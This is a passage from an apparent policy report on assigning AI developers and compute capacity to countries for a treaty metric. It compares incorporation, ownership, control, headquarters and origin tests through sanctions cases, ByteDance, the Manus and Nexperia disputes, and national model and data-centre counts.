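The British government soon distanced itself from this reading. Comsure's *Sanctions Mints 2 Russian banks Mr Putin and the question of control* quotes its statement that Putin does not control every entity in the Russian economy merely because he is president, and that finding control over a private company requires evidence in each case. In November 2023 the High Court took a narrower view in *Litasco*, a claim by the trading arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil. According to JD Supra's *Losing control*, the judge contrasted the state-owned bank in *Mints* with private companies such as Litasco and Lukoil, and did not find that Putin currently controlled them.

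The uncertainty put trustees in a difficult position in a third case, the High Court's *Kevin Hellard & Ors v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024). The trustees of a bankrupt Russian banker living in London wanted to know whether sanctions applied to four failed Russian banks, which made up 52.88% of the £741 million in creditors' claims and held four of the five seats on the creditors' committee. The trustees risked prosecution and heavy fines if they wrongly let the banks take part, but the banks could sue if they were wrongly excluded. OFSI, the Treasury office that enforces British sanctions, gave general guidance but declined to say whether the banks were covered, citing limited resources.

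The judge told the trustees to treat the banks as free of sanctions unless new evidence emerged. He distinguished four kinds of control, according to whether it rests on a legal right or only on influence in practice, and whether the person already has it or could acquire it later. An option to buy a company's shares, for example, is a legal right to future control. Herbert Smith Freehills' *High Court highlights four distinct categories of control* notes that this interpretation differs from those in *Mints* and *Litasco*. Hill Dickinson's *Further clarification on meaning of ownership or control by a designated person* (2024) concludes from the judgment that control must be current and demonstrable.

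The appeal judges' remarks about National Bank Trust in *Mints* are still causing legal difficulty. They brought another group of trustees before the High Court in *Thomas and others v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2025). In *Applying UK Sanctions to group structures*, Steinmetz (2026) still describes the test as complex to apply to company groups.

For a risk metric, the narrower reading of control, which looks for the people who actually direct the company's business, is much more useful. The Chinese government can probably get its way with any company in China if it cares enough, and the American government has considerable power over American companies. If that power counted as control, the test would assign every developer to whichever state has power over it, which only repeats the question of jurisdiction.

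### Votes, contracts and trusts

Founders of technology companies often keep control through shares that carry ten votes each, while outside investors get one vote per share. If founders hold a fraction *f* of all the shares, and all of theirs carry ten votes, they have 10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*) of the votes, which is a majority once *f* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. Mark Zuckerberg has around 60% of the votes in Meta with roughly 13% of its shares. Applying an ownership test to Meta would mean sorting through a very large number of investors, but under a control test the company has one controller, Zuckerberg, who is an American citizen.

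Contracts can give control with no shares at all. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so offshore parent companies use an arrangement known as a variable interest entity, after a term in American accounting rules. Chinese citizens, often the founders, own the company in China that holds the necessary licences. The offshore parent owns a second Chinese company, which makes several contracts with the licence holder and its shareholders:

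- The licence holder pays most of its profits to the second company as fees for services.
- The shareholders let the second company use their votes.
- They also pledge their shares to it as security and give it an option to buy them.

The parent can then include the licence holder in its accounts as if it were a subsidiary. The ownership test ties the licence holder to the Chinese citizens, not the parent. The EU's criteria would tie it to the parent, because they include dominant influence under a contract.

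This kind of control is less secure than ownership because it depends on the shareholders keeping their word and on Chinese courts enforcing the contracts if they don't. In 2011 Yahoo, which then owned about 43% of Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba's payment business, Alipay, had passed to a Chinese company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Alibaba said it had to do this to get a payment licence. Yahoo said that neither Alibaba's board nor its main shareholders had approved the move. A metric that treated the offshore parent as the controller would usually be right, but it could be wrong when a founder or the Chinese government wanted something that foreign investors did not.

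Some American developers have separated control from ownership to protect a public mission. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of the company that develops the models, and Microsoft owned about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest, so no single shareholder was close to half. But the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time. That power would make it the controller under the EU's criteria and under the first British condition.

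Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no claim on the company's profits, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors and eventually most of the board. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so it is debatable who has final control.

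Neither case matters much for a metric today, because both bodies are American, like the companies they oversee. A harder case would arise if a developer's founders put the voting shares into a Jersey trust with trustees from five countries. Someone applying a control test could identify the trustees but still couldn't tie the company to one state.

### The headquarters test in American chip rules

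American export rules for AI chips avoid this problem by relying on where a company is run from. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply the chips to any company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in", Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement applies even when such companies are located outside those places. Sellers therefore have to check the customer's whole group, as *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) advises.

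In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the same test to rented computing. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this was necessary because American controls had not stopped data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. The new provision, § 744.24, has been in force since 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company covered by the headquarters test.

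Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold.

Suppose a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary, which has its own managers and engineers, rents 2,000 H100s in Norway. The subsidiary is headquartered in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so § 744.24 applies. It would still apply if Americans owned most of the group's shares, and it should still apply if the parent were registered in the Cayman Islands, provided its headquarters were really in China.

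The word "or" means the test would also cover the Shanghai subsidiary of an American group, because the subsidiary is itself headquartered in China. The November rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States and suppliers meet certain reporting requirements. A Californian subsidiary of a Chinese group would count as both American and Chinese under these tests. BIS can require a licence because of the Chinese link and disregard the American one, but a metric that has to place each company in a single state would need an order of priority, presumably with the ultimate parent first. If nobody controls the company that owns Tern, that order would assign Tern to Q.

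The May guidance does not define "headquartered". It is obvious where most developers are headquartered, but the term could raise the same difficulties as the real seat approach. BIS also requires data centres to investigate whether anyone in China or the other listed places owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. These checks should help expose a head office that exists mainly on paper.

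Anthropic's own rule combines headquarters with ownership. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic reasoned that the authorities in those places could require such customers to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

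Anthropic's rule traces a company's shares to an owner, as sanctions tests do, but then also places that owner in a country. The 50% clause alone would not cover a Singapore start-up owned by a Chinese citizen rather than a Chinese company, or a joint venture in which a Chinese group holds exactly half. Anthropic also refers more generally to control from unsupported regions, which might cover both.

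### ByteDance under each test

Almost every test gives a different answer for ByteDance, which is best known for TikTok and also trains the Doubao family of language models. The parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands. In a May 2024 court filing, the group stated that institutional investors from around the world owned 58% of it, its founder Zhang Yiming 21%, and its employees another 21%. No single owner was near 50%. Applying the ownership test would mean assigning every investor to a country, which is difficult because many are funds that manage other people's money. Several of the largest investors are American. If American holdings added up to more than half, the test would make ByteDance an American company, although neither the US nor the Chinese government considers it one.

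Under the control test, the company's nationality depends on Zhang, who reportedly has more than half of the votes. The filing described him as a Chinese national living in Singapore, so the result depends on whether the metric uses citizenship or residence. Since 2021, a Chinese state-backed investor has also held 1% of one of ByteDance's main subsidiaries in Beijing, with the right to appoint one of its three directors. This gives the state some influence over that subsidiary, but not a majority of its board. The headquarters test points more clearly to China, because the group is run mainly from Beijing.

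In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business. The law's definition of control by a "foreign adversary" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) combines all the tests. It covers people domiciled in one of these countries and companies organised, headquartered or mainly active there. It also covers companies in which such people or companies hold at least 20%, and anyone else subject to their direction or control. The law also names ByteDance and TikTok, so nobody had to apply the definition to them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

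Zhang's 21% stake would narrowly meet the 20% threshold. But because the definition refers to domicile, not citizenship, his stake would count only if his permanent home were still in China. The other parts of the definition would probably cover ByteDance anyway.

The threshold mattered more in the eventual deal. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a new joint venture. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Other investors, some connected with existing ByteDance shareholders, hold the rest. Most of the seven directors are American. The venture retrains TikTok's recommendation algorithm on data from American users, but under a licence from ByteDance, which also kept control of TikTok's advertising and online shopping in the United States.

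| Test | ByteDance | TikTok's American joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Cayman Islands | United States |
| Ownership, 50% | No clear answer | Probably United States |
| Ownership, 20% | China, if Zhang is domiciled there | ByteDance's stake falls 0.1 points short |
| Control | China or Singapore, through Zhang | United States, though the licence leaves room for argument |
| Headquarters | China | United States |

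President Trump had already decided in September 2025 that a deal like this would satisfy the law. Some members of Congress doubted it, because the law also bars cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm. The joint venture would change a risk metric very little, because it runs an app, while the teams that train ByteDance's language models stayed with ByteDance. Most of the group's score would therefore go to whichever state the parent is assigned to. The headquarters test seems to give the most sensible answer here, because the people who decide what ByteDance trains work mainly in China, where Chinese officials have authority over them.

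### What the tests miss

Ownership and control tests work only if someone knows who owns and controls the company. Listed companies have to disclose their large shareholders, but many start-ups are private, and some countries keep no public record of who owns a company. An owner can also use a nominee, who holds the shares in their own name for the owner. The Russian businessman Andrey Melnichenko gave up his interest in the fertiliser company EuroChem and the coal company SUEK in March 2022, the day before the EU put him on its sanctions list. His wife became the beneficiary, and the EU sanctioned her three months later.

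The High Court records that OFSI recommends, among other steps, examining a company's formal ownership, looking for influence in practice, searching public sources and asking the company directly. An international secretariat could do the same, but it would lack the threat of fines and prison that makes banks and companies cooperate in Britain. A treaty could partly remedy this by following the Affiliates Rule, which leaves the exporter to resolve any doubt about a customer's owners. The treaty could presume that a developer belongs to the state where its known owners or managers are, until the developer produces evidence to the contrary.

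Widely held companies such as Tencent pose a different problem, because their ownership may not tie them to a state even when all the facts are public. Many shareholders are funds, and a fund managed in New York may be investing the pensions of Norwegian teachers. A control test may also find no controlling shareholder, only managers whom the shareholders could in theory replace. The headquarters test works better here because it does not require identifying an owner.

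Any fixed threshold also encourages owners to keep their stakes just below it, as ByteDance's 19.9% illustrates. OFAC faced this problem with EN+, a Russian energy and metals group it had put on its sanctions list in 2018 because of its owner, Oleg Deripaska. Deripaska agreed to reduce his stake from about 70% to less than 45%, which would have been enough to free the company under the 50 Percent Rule alone. Before lifting the sanctions in January 2019, OFAC also limited him to 35% of the votes, gave the votes on his remaining shares to an independent party, and required a board with a majority of independent directors.

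## What did the Manus case show about companies that change country?

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research by operating a computer on its own. In 2025 the start-up behind it moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and then sold itself to Meta. By the end of December the company did not count as Chinese under the incorporation, ownership or headquarters test. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale, and Meta gave up the company.

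### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

The first Manus company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, dates from April 2022. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case, the company's engineers wrote the early version of Manus, and the founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the company in early 2025. The group added a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., in about 2023, well before it released Manus in March 2025.

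In April 2025 the group raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, at a reported value of about $500 million. American rules in force since that January restricted investment in Chinese AI companies, so American investors had good reason to want such companies out of China. 宋 (2026) reports in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* that Benchmark wanted Manus to close its Chinese operations completely, while Chinese regulators did not want AI engineers to leave. Within months Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. It had about 120 staff in China and kept only about 40 for the move. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue above $100 million.

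Manus announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, but most press estimates were between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China (Chan, Leung and Chan, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). The sale closed the same month, and Meta had already integrated the business when China ordered the acquisition unwound, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

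China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine the deal under its rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment abroad. In March officials called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). But The Wall Street Journal, as Chambers notes, described advice to two executives not to travel rather than a formal exit ban. The ministry said in April that it was not aware of the matter.

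The order to undo the deal came on 27 April. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that from the start of June, Meta shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems and told its own employees to stop using Manus for internal projects. It also reports that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. On 11 August Manus told its users that it would become independent again. This involved deleting some users' data from 29 December onwards, though those users could back it up and restore it, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). By September Manus was operating under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

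It is less clear who owns Manus now. In June three early investors, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy it back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture registered in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In July the investors discussed a version of the deal that could make Tencent the largest shareholder, with less than half the shares. 宋 cautions that the August announcement did not mean the parties had agreed on the price, shareholdings or governance.

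### The security review and its reach

The order came from an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The office reviews foreign investment for national security risks. Under rules that took effect in January 2021, foreign investors must notify it before they take control of a business in a sensitive field, such as important information technology. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that control means holding more than half the shares, or having material influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The office can approve a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the deal has already closed, the office can order the parties to reverse it, and Chinese law allows no appeal.

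Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) suggests a practical reason for using the security review instead of export controls. China's list of controlled technologies had no specific entry for AI agents or large language models, and the security review does not require officials to identify a controlled technology.

It was unclear whether the rules covered the Manus deal. They apply to investments that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within China, according to the text in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator* (2020), but an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Lawyers had already noticed the ambiguity. In Caixin Global's *Five Things to Know About China's New National Security Review* (2021), lawyers at Paul, Weiss say that the word "indirectly" gives the review office discretion over which deals to review. The Chinese law firm Fangda Partners noted that it is unclear whether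 the rules cover a deal between two foreign companies, but that a broad reading could include buying a foreign company with a Chinese subsidiary.

Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026) sets out two arguments Beijing might use. One is that the original Manus business still had some presence in China. The other is that the technology should never have left, so China never lost jurisdiction over it.

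The first argument depends on whether the group still had a Chinese entity in December 2025, which is uncertain. Morgan Lewis writes that the group had dissolved its original Chinese company before the sale. Chambers treats Chinese entities as the basis of China's power over the deal but doesn't establish whether the group still had any. If it did, China could rely on the broad reading that Fangda described, which is an ordinary territorial claim. Otherwise, China was claiming power over a foreign company because of where the company used to be.

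### What the order left out

The published order does not resolve this. In a single sentence, the office prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from it, without giving reasons or naming Meta. Its motives therefore have to be inferred. Zhou suggests it was likely concerned about losing technology, data and skilled staff to an American rival, and about a restructuring that looked like an attempt to avoid Chinese regulation.

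Morgan Lewis goes further and describes the principle as "origin over domicile". It says officials looked at where engineers had developed the technology and gained their expertise, and at how the intellectual property left China. Chambers finds some support in the wording, because the office referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than of shares in a Singapore company. That might mean officials saw the product, the technology and the team as one thing, whichever company held them. But this evidence is thin. The English text of Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) refers to "the Manus acquisition project", which suggests that the project was simply the deal. The translation quoted in Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) omits the word.

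Meta said the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution. *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta then chose not to fight the order, so no court or tribunal has tested China's claim. Manus was incorporated in Singapore, which made Singapore the natural state to object on its behalf under the rule in *Barcelona Traction*. Singapore's government does not appear to have objected publicly. NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) quotes Dylan Loh, an academic at the Singapore university, who saw the order as a signal that China would guard its AI talent, technology and data more closely, but he was giving his own opinion and not Singapore's position.

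### Is there an origin test?

An origin test would assign a company to the state where its technology and team developed, even after the company had left. Neither its place of incorporation nor its ownership shows where that was. Meta's purchase made Manus an American-owned Singapore company, but an origin test would still assign it to the state where its engineers wrote the first version.

The founders' nationality explains Manus's difficulties less well than the place of development does. 宋 compares Manus with Genspark, another agent company with an ethnically Chinese team, which has been headquartered in Palo Alto from the start and has faced far smaller difficulties. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, likewise argued that China had not banned AI companies from going abroad.

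The founders' presence in China probably mattered more for enforcement than for the legal claim. Morgan Lewis argues that China's ability to enforce such an order depends on remaining ties, such as the founders' families and the buyer's business there. Meta, the buyer, had a lot to lose because customers in China, mostly advertisers trying to reach people abroad, brought it about $18 billion of revenue in 2024, even though China blocks its social networks.

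China may have based its order stopping the sale of Manus on the sale's effects in China, without regarding Manus as a Chinese company for other purposes. Chambers recalls that in 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its effect on European markets. The Commission did not need to treat either company as European to do so.

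As part of a risk metric, an origin test would also be hard to apply. It has no obvious end date, so a company that left China as a small start-up might still count towards China twenty years later. It would also have to specify whose technology matters. Manus relied on outside models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, so much of its capability came from developers in the United States and China. (A metric based on training large models would give Manus itself little or no score.)

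The argument for counting a company's origin rests on what the original country contributed to its capability. Chambers objects to founders who use China's data, inexpensive engineers and cheap electricity to build a product and then sell it to an American company. The same reasoning would support counting part of a relocated developer towards China in a scoring treaty. But China used its power over Manus to keep a valuable company from coming under American ownership, and it might argue differently if a company's link to China brought heavier duties.

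The United States might still hold China to its claimed link with relocated companies. Morgan Lewis expects American regulators to take the Manus order as evidence that such companies remain under Chinese authority. China may also have less need in future to claim authority over companies that have left. According to Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, rules in force since 1 July 2026 give the government great power over investment abroad by companies and individuals in China. Officials could use them to stop a similar company from leaving while its people and assets were still in China.

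### Nexperia

The Dutch government had the opposite problem with Nexperia, a chipmaker that grew out of Philips and was based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, but had a Chinese owner. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that the owner, Wingtech, bought all of Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion. In September 2025 the government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that let a minister block or reverse the company's decisions. The government cited poor governance and the risk to Europe's chip supply.

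In October 2025 the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director of Nexperia. It also put almost all the votes on Wingtech's Nexperia shares under independent administration. The government suspended its own order in November, but the court's measures remained in force. Wingtech still owns Nexperia, but it cannot use its shares to run the company.

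Dutch power proved much weaker in China. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Chinese business has since found its own suppliers and resumed work there. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May 2026, demanding 8 billion yuan and the return of control. The court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets, along with shares in five Chinese subsidiaries. In November Nexperia sued in Amsterdam for $2 billion, accusing Wingtech and others of building a rival supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

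On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber allowed the officials it had appointed to look for new investors and ordered Wingtech not to interfere. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that violating most of the obligations carries a fine of €5 million per breach or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. It also says the officials proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny that they are currently seeking to divide Nexperia but acknowledge that Wingtech already controls the Chinese subsidiaries in practice.

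| Test | Manus after Meta's purchase | Nexperia in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Singapore | Netherlands |
| Ownership | United States | China |
| Company's own headquarters | Singapore | Netherlands |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | United States | China |
| State that could compel the business | China | Netherlands for the Dutch company, China for the plant in Dongguan |

None of the tests predicts the last row for both companies. A metric that prioritized the ultimate parent's headquarters would assign all of Nexperia to China, although Dutch officials run most of it. The incorporation test works better for Nexperia, but it misses the Dongguan plant and fails for Manus. Each government succeeded where it could reach people, assets or business interests, which suggests that a metric for the power to regulate should include these as well as a company's formal nationality.

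Two cases cannot establish how much weight such ties should have. Both arose from the rivalry between China and Western countries, and both became well known because governments intervened. Companies that moved abroad without trouble attract less attention, so these disputes don't show how often a former home state keeps its power. The Chinese office gave no reasons, and Wingtech plans to appeal the latest Dutch ruling. Both disputes were about who should own or run a company. Neither government tried to stop a developer from training a model, and the power to do that is what an AI treaty would most depend on.

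## How do existing statistics divide multinational firms among countries?

Several groups publish national totals for AI models or computing power, so they must decide which country each company counts towards. They wrote their rules for researchers and policymakers rather than for a treaty, and the rules differ even between groups that use the same data.

### Counting models

Many national counts of AI models start from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The database records 3,731 models and classifies 1,128 as notable because they meet at least one criterion, such as many citations, a large training cost or state-of-the-art performance. Its country field lists the country or countries "associated with the developing organization(s)". If a single organisation has ties to several countries, Epoch AI can label it "Multinational".

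That definition does not specify what counts as an association. A company's registration, its head office or a large research team might all qualify. The label "Multinational" sensibly avoids false precision in a database, but it would not work in a scoring treaty, because a developer with that label would count towards no state. The largest developers are also the most likely to have laboratories in several countries.

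Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, uses Epoch AI's list of notable models but describes a different rule for assigning them to countries. A model counts towards a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there. If forty researchers in P and one at a university in Q wrote the paper on Tern's latest model, P and Q would each gain one model. Stanford HAI acknowledges that this can double-count models.

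The rule also requires a list of authors. Epoch AI has one for 73% of the models in its database, and developers often announce commercial models without a conventional paper. When a model has no author list, analysts have to use the organisation instead.

For 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 50 notable models to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and 1 each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The British total is hard to reconcile with the one-author rule, since many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London. Stanford HAI may instead have used Epoch AI's labels for organisations. These totals add up to 89, but the report elsewhere gives 95 notable models for the year, so at least six belong to places missing from the chart or to no particular country.

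Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses Epoch AI's records of models trained with more than 10^23 operations. One part of the page refers to the location of the authors' "primary organization", which suggests one country per model, but according to the notes, a model whose authors work at several institutions can count towards several countries.

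These totals are good enough to show that most leading developers are American or Chinese. They are a poor measure of risk, because a small research model adds as much to a country's total as the most powerful model of the year. OpenAI accounts for 19 of the 95 models, so the American total depends partly on how often one company releases models. Stanford HAI also warns that the database is not a census, and the totals for past years change as Epoch AI adds older models.

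Weighting each model by its training computation would help, but Epoch AI has a figure for only 38% of the models in its database. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose many of the details that would make training computation easy to estimate. Complete figures would still not show where a developer trained its models, who receives the profits or which government could have stopped the training.

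### Counting data centres

A data centre has a definite location, but several companies may have a claim to the computing power inside it. Suppose the data centre Tern uses in S belongs to a cloud company from a fourth state, T. A count by location assigns the machines to S, and a count by owner assigns them to T. A count by user assigns them to P or Q, depending on whether the user is taken to be Tern or its parent.

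Counting data centres is the crudest approach. Stanford HAI reports 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, but cautions that these figures ignore size and computing capacity. China has far more computing power than Germany despite having fewer data centres by this count. Better figures are hard to get because the big cloud companies do not publish how their data centres are distributed. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), most estimates put roughly half of the world's data centre capacity in the United States.

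Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, looked at who operates the rest. Many governments subsidise local data centres to depend less on foreign powers. The researchers wanted to know how often a foreign government could still claim jurisdiction over these centres because the operator was one of its own companies.

During 2024, they used the AI search tool Perplexity to ask whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If that produced nothing clear, they searched Google and trade databases. They recorded 26 facts about each project from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked the entries by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, with a reported value of $360 billion.

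Richardson and colleagues define an operator as a company that runs a data centre or provides cloud services from it. They assigned each operator's nationality by its headquarters, so Alibaba is Chinese in their data, although its parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so they used investment as a proxy for computing power.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
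|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including projects in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of the projects but nearly half of the total by value, so the average American-run project is worth about four times as much as the average of the others. American companies were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries, many of them in Europe and the Americas. Chinese companies were the only ones in 8, mostly in Africa and South Asia. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both.

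The biggest weakness is that 53% of the projects, with 36% of the investment, have no identified operator. Some were still at the planning stage and had not announced one. Excluding all projects without an identified operator raises the American share of investment from 48% to about 75%, so the 48% could be much too low. It could also be too high, because China publishes little about its data centres and American companies probably run few of those.

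The search question may also have skewed the sample, because asking about "sovereign" projects and partnerships with large companies is likely to find schemes that governments have publicised and miss ordinary commercial data centres. Investment is also an imperfect proxy, since construction costs vary between countries and large buyers get discounts on chips. About 12% of the projects had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks, so some of the planned investment may never produce any computing power. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, which makes them old for an industry growing this fast.

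The paper gives a summary figure of about 53% for the share of investment under foreign operators, but the share should be about 49%. The 53% appears to be the American 48% plus the Chinese 5%. Most of that 5% is in China, where Chinese companies are not foreign, and their projects elsewhere make up only 1%.

Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate how much of the world's computing power the United States could reach. They take an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is on American territory and add the American-operated share of the other 46%:

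0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

Using the 56% figure for AI projects gives a result of about 80%. The missing operators would make the estimate uncertain even if the sample were representative. If all of them were American, the 48% would become 84% and the total would be about 93%.

The 76% is an estimate of the American government's possible legal reach, not the American share of a fixed total. It counts data centres in the United States by location and those abroad by the operator's nationality. If Norway used the same method, it would also claim the American-run data centres on its territory, and the national figures would add up to more than 100%. The researchers point out that, besides legal reach, control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. Wingtech's dispute with the Netherlands suggests that an owner's nationality may help little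 when the host government objects.

### The Oxford census

A team at the University of Oxford has counted the same computing power in more than one way, which makes the effect of the rule easier to see. The team counts cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centres that customers can choose when they rent computing. Its first census, *Compute North vs. Compute South* by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, used the websites of six American and Chinese cloud companies to list their regions as of October 2023. It found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions offered the graphics chips used for AI.

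By that count China was ahead, with 27 AI regions against 22 in the United States. But eight of the American regions offered Nvidia's H100, then the best chip available, and none of the Chinese ones did. The only other H100 region was in the Netherlands. The census recorded which chips a region offered but not how many, and it omitted Google's own AI chips. Experts the researchers interviewed thought American regions usually had more chips of any given type, so the count probably understated the American lead.

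A later paper by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) separates three questions that arguments about "compute sovereignty" tend to treat as one: how much AI computing a country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. They expanded the census to nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the results by territory, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives them by provider nationality. Both sets of figures total 132 AI regions.

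| | By territory | By the provider's nationality |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 (20%) | 87 (66%) |
| China | 22 (17%) | 39 (30%) |
| European Union (for providers, Europe) | 27 (20%) | 6 (5%) |
| Everywhere else | 57 (43%) | 0 |

The European Union has slightly more regions than the United States when they are counted by territory, but American companies have more than fourteen times as many as European companies. The United States contains only 26 regions in total, so at least 61 of the American companies' regions must be in other countries.

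The zero in the last row is partly due to the researchers' choice of three American, three Chinese and three European providers, which meant that no other country could have scored above zero. ITPro reports that they acknowledge smaller local providers may add meaningfully to their own countries' capacity. A census that included those providers would probably still show a large shift towards the United States, but a less complete one.

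Counting by chip supplier would concentrate the totals further, because most chips come from Nvidia. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project outside the United States whose chips they could identify used American-designed chips. This may be the right measure for a government deciding whether to restrict exports, but it is a poor guide to who can stop a training run, because a supplier has little power over ordinary chips it has already delivered.

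The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has adopted and automated the Oxford method. Its staff now query cloud companies' systems directly and sort locations by whether the best chip offered there can train models or only run them. But the companies still do not reveal how many chips each location has, so a site with a hundred H100s can count as much as one with a hundred thousand.

A country's share depends heavily on whether a count accounts for size. The United States has only a fifth of the AI regions in the Oxford census, but in May 2025 it had about three-quarters of the total performance of the clusters Epoch AI tracks, while China had 15%. Epoch AI counts these clusters by location and records their owners separately. For example, it lists the second phase of Stargate UAE, a planned data centre in Abu Dhabi, under the United Arab Emirates, with OpenAI's Stargate venture as the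 owner. A count by the owner's nationality would presumably move it to the United States.

Epoch AI's figures on chip owners count chips by company and assign rented chips to the cloud company, not the developer using them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have very little computing power in these figures because they rent nearly all of what they use. That does not affect the national totals much, since their main suppliers are also American. But if a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, a count by owner assigns them to the United States, a count by location to Malaysia and a count by user to China.

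### Investment in offshore companies

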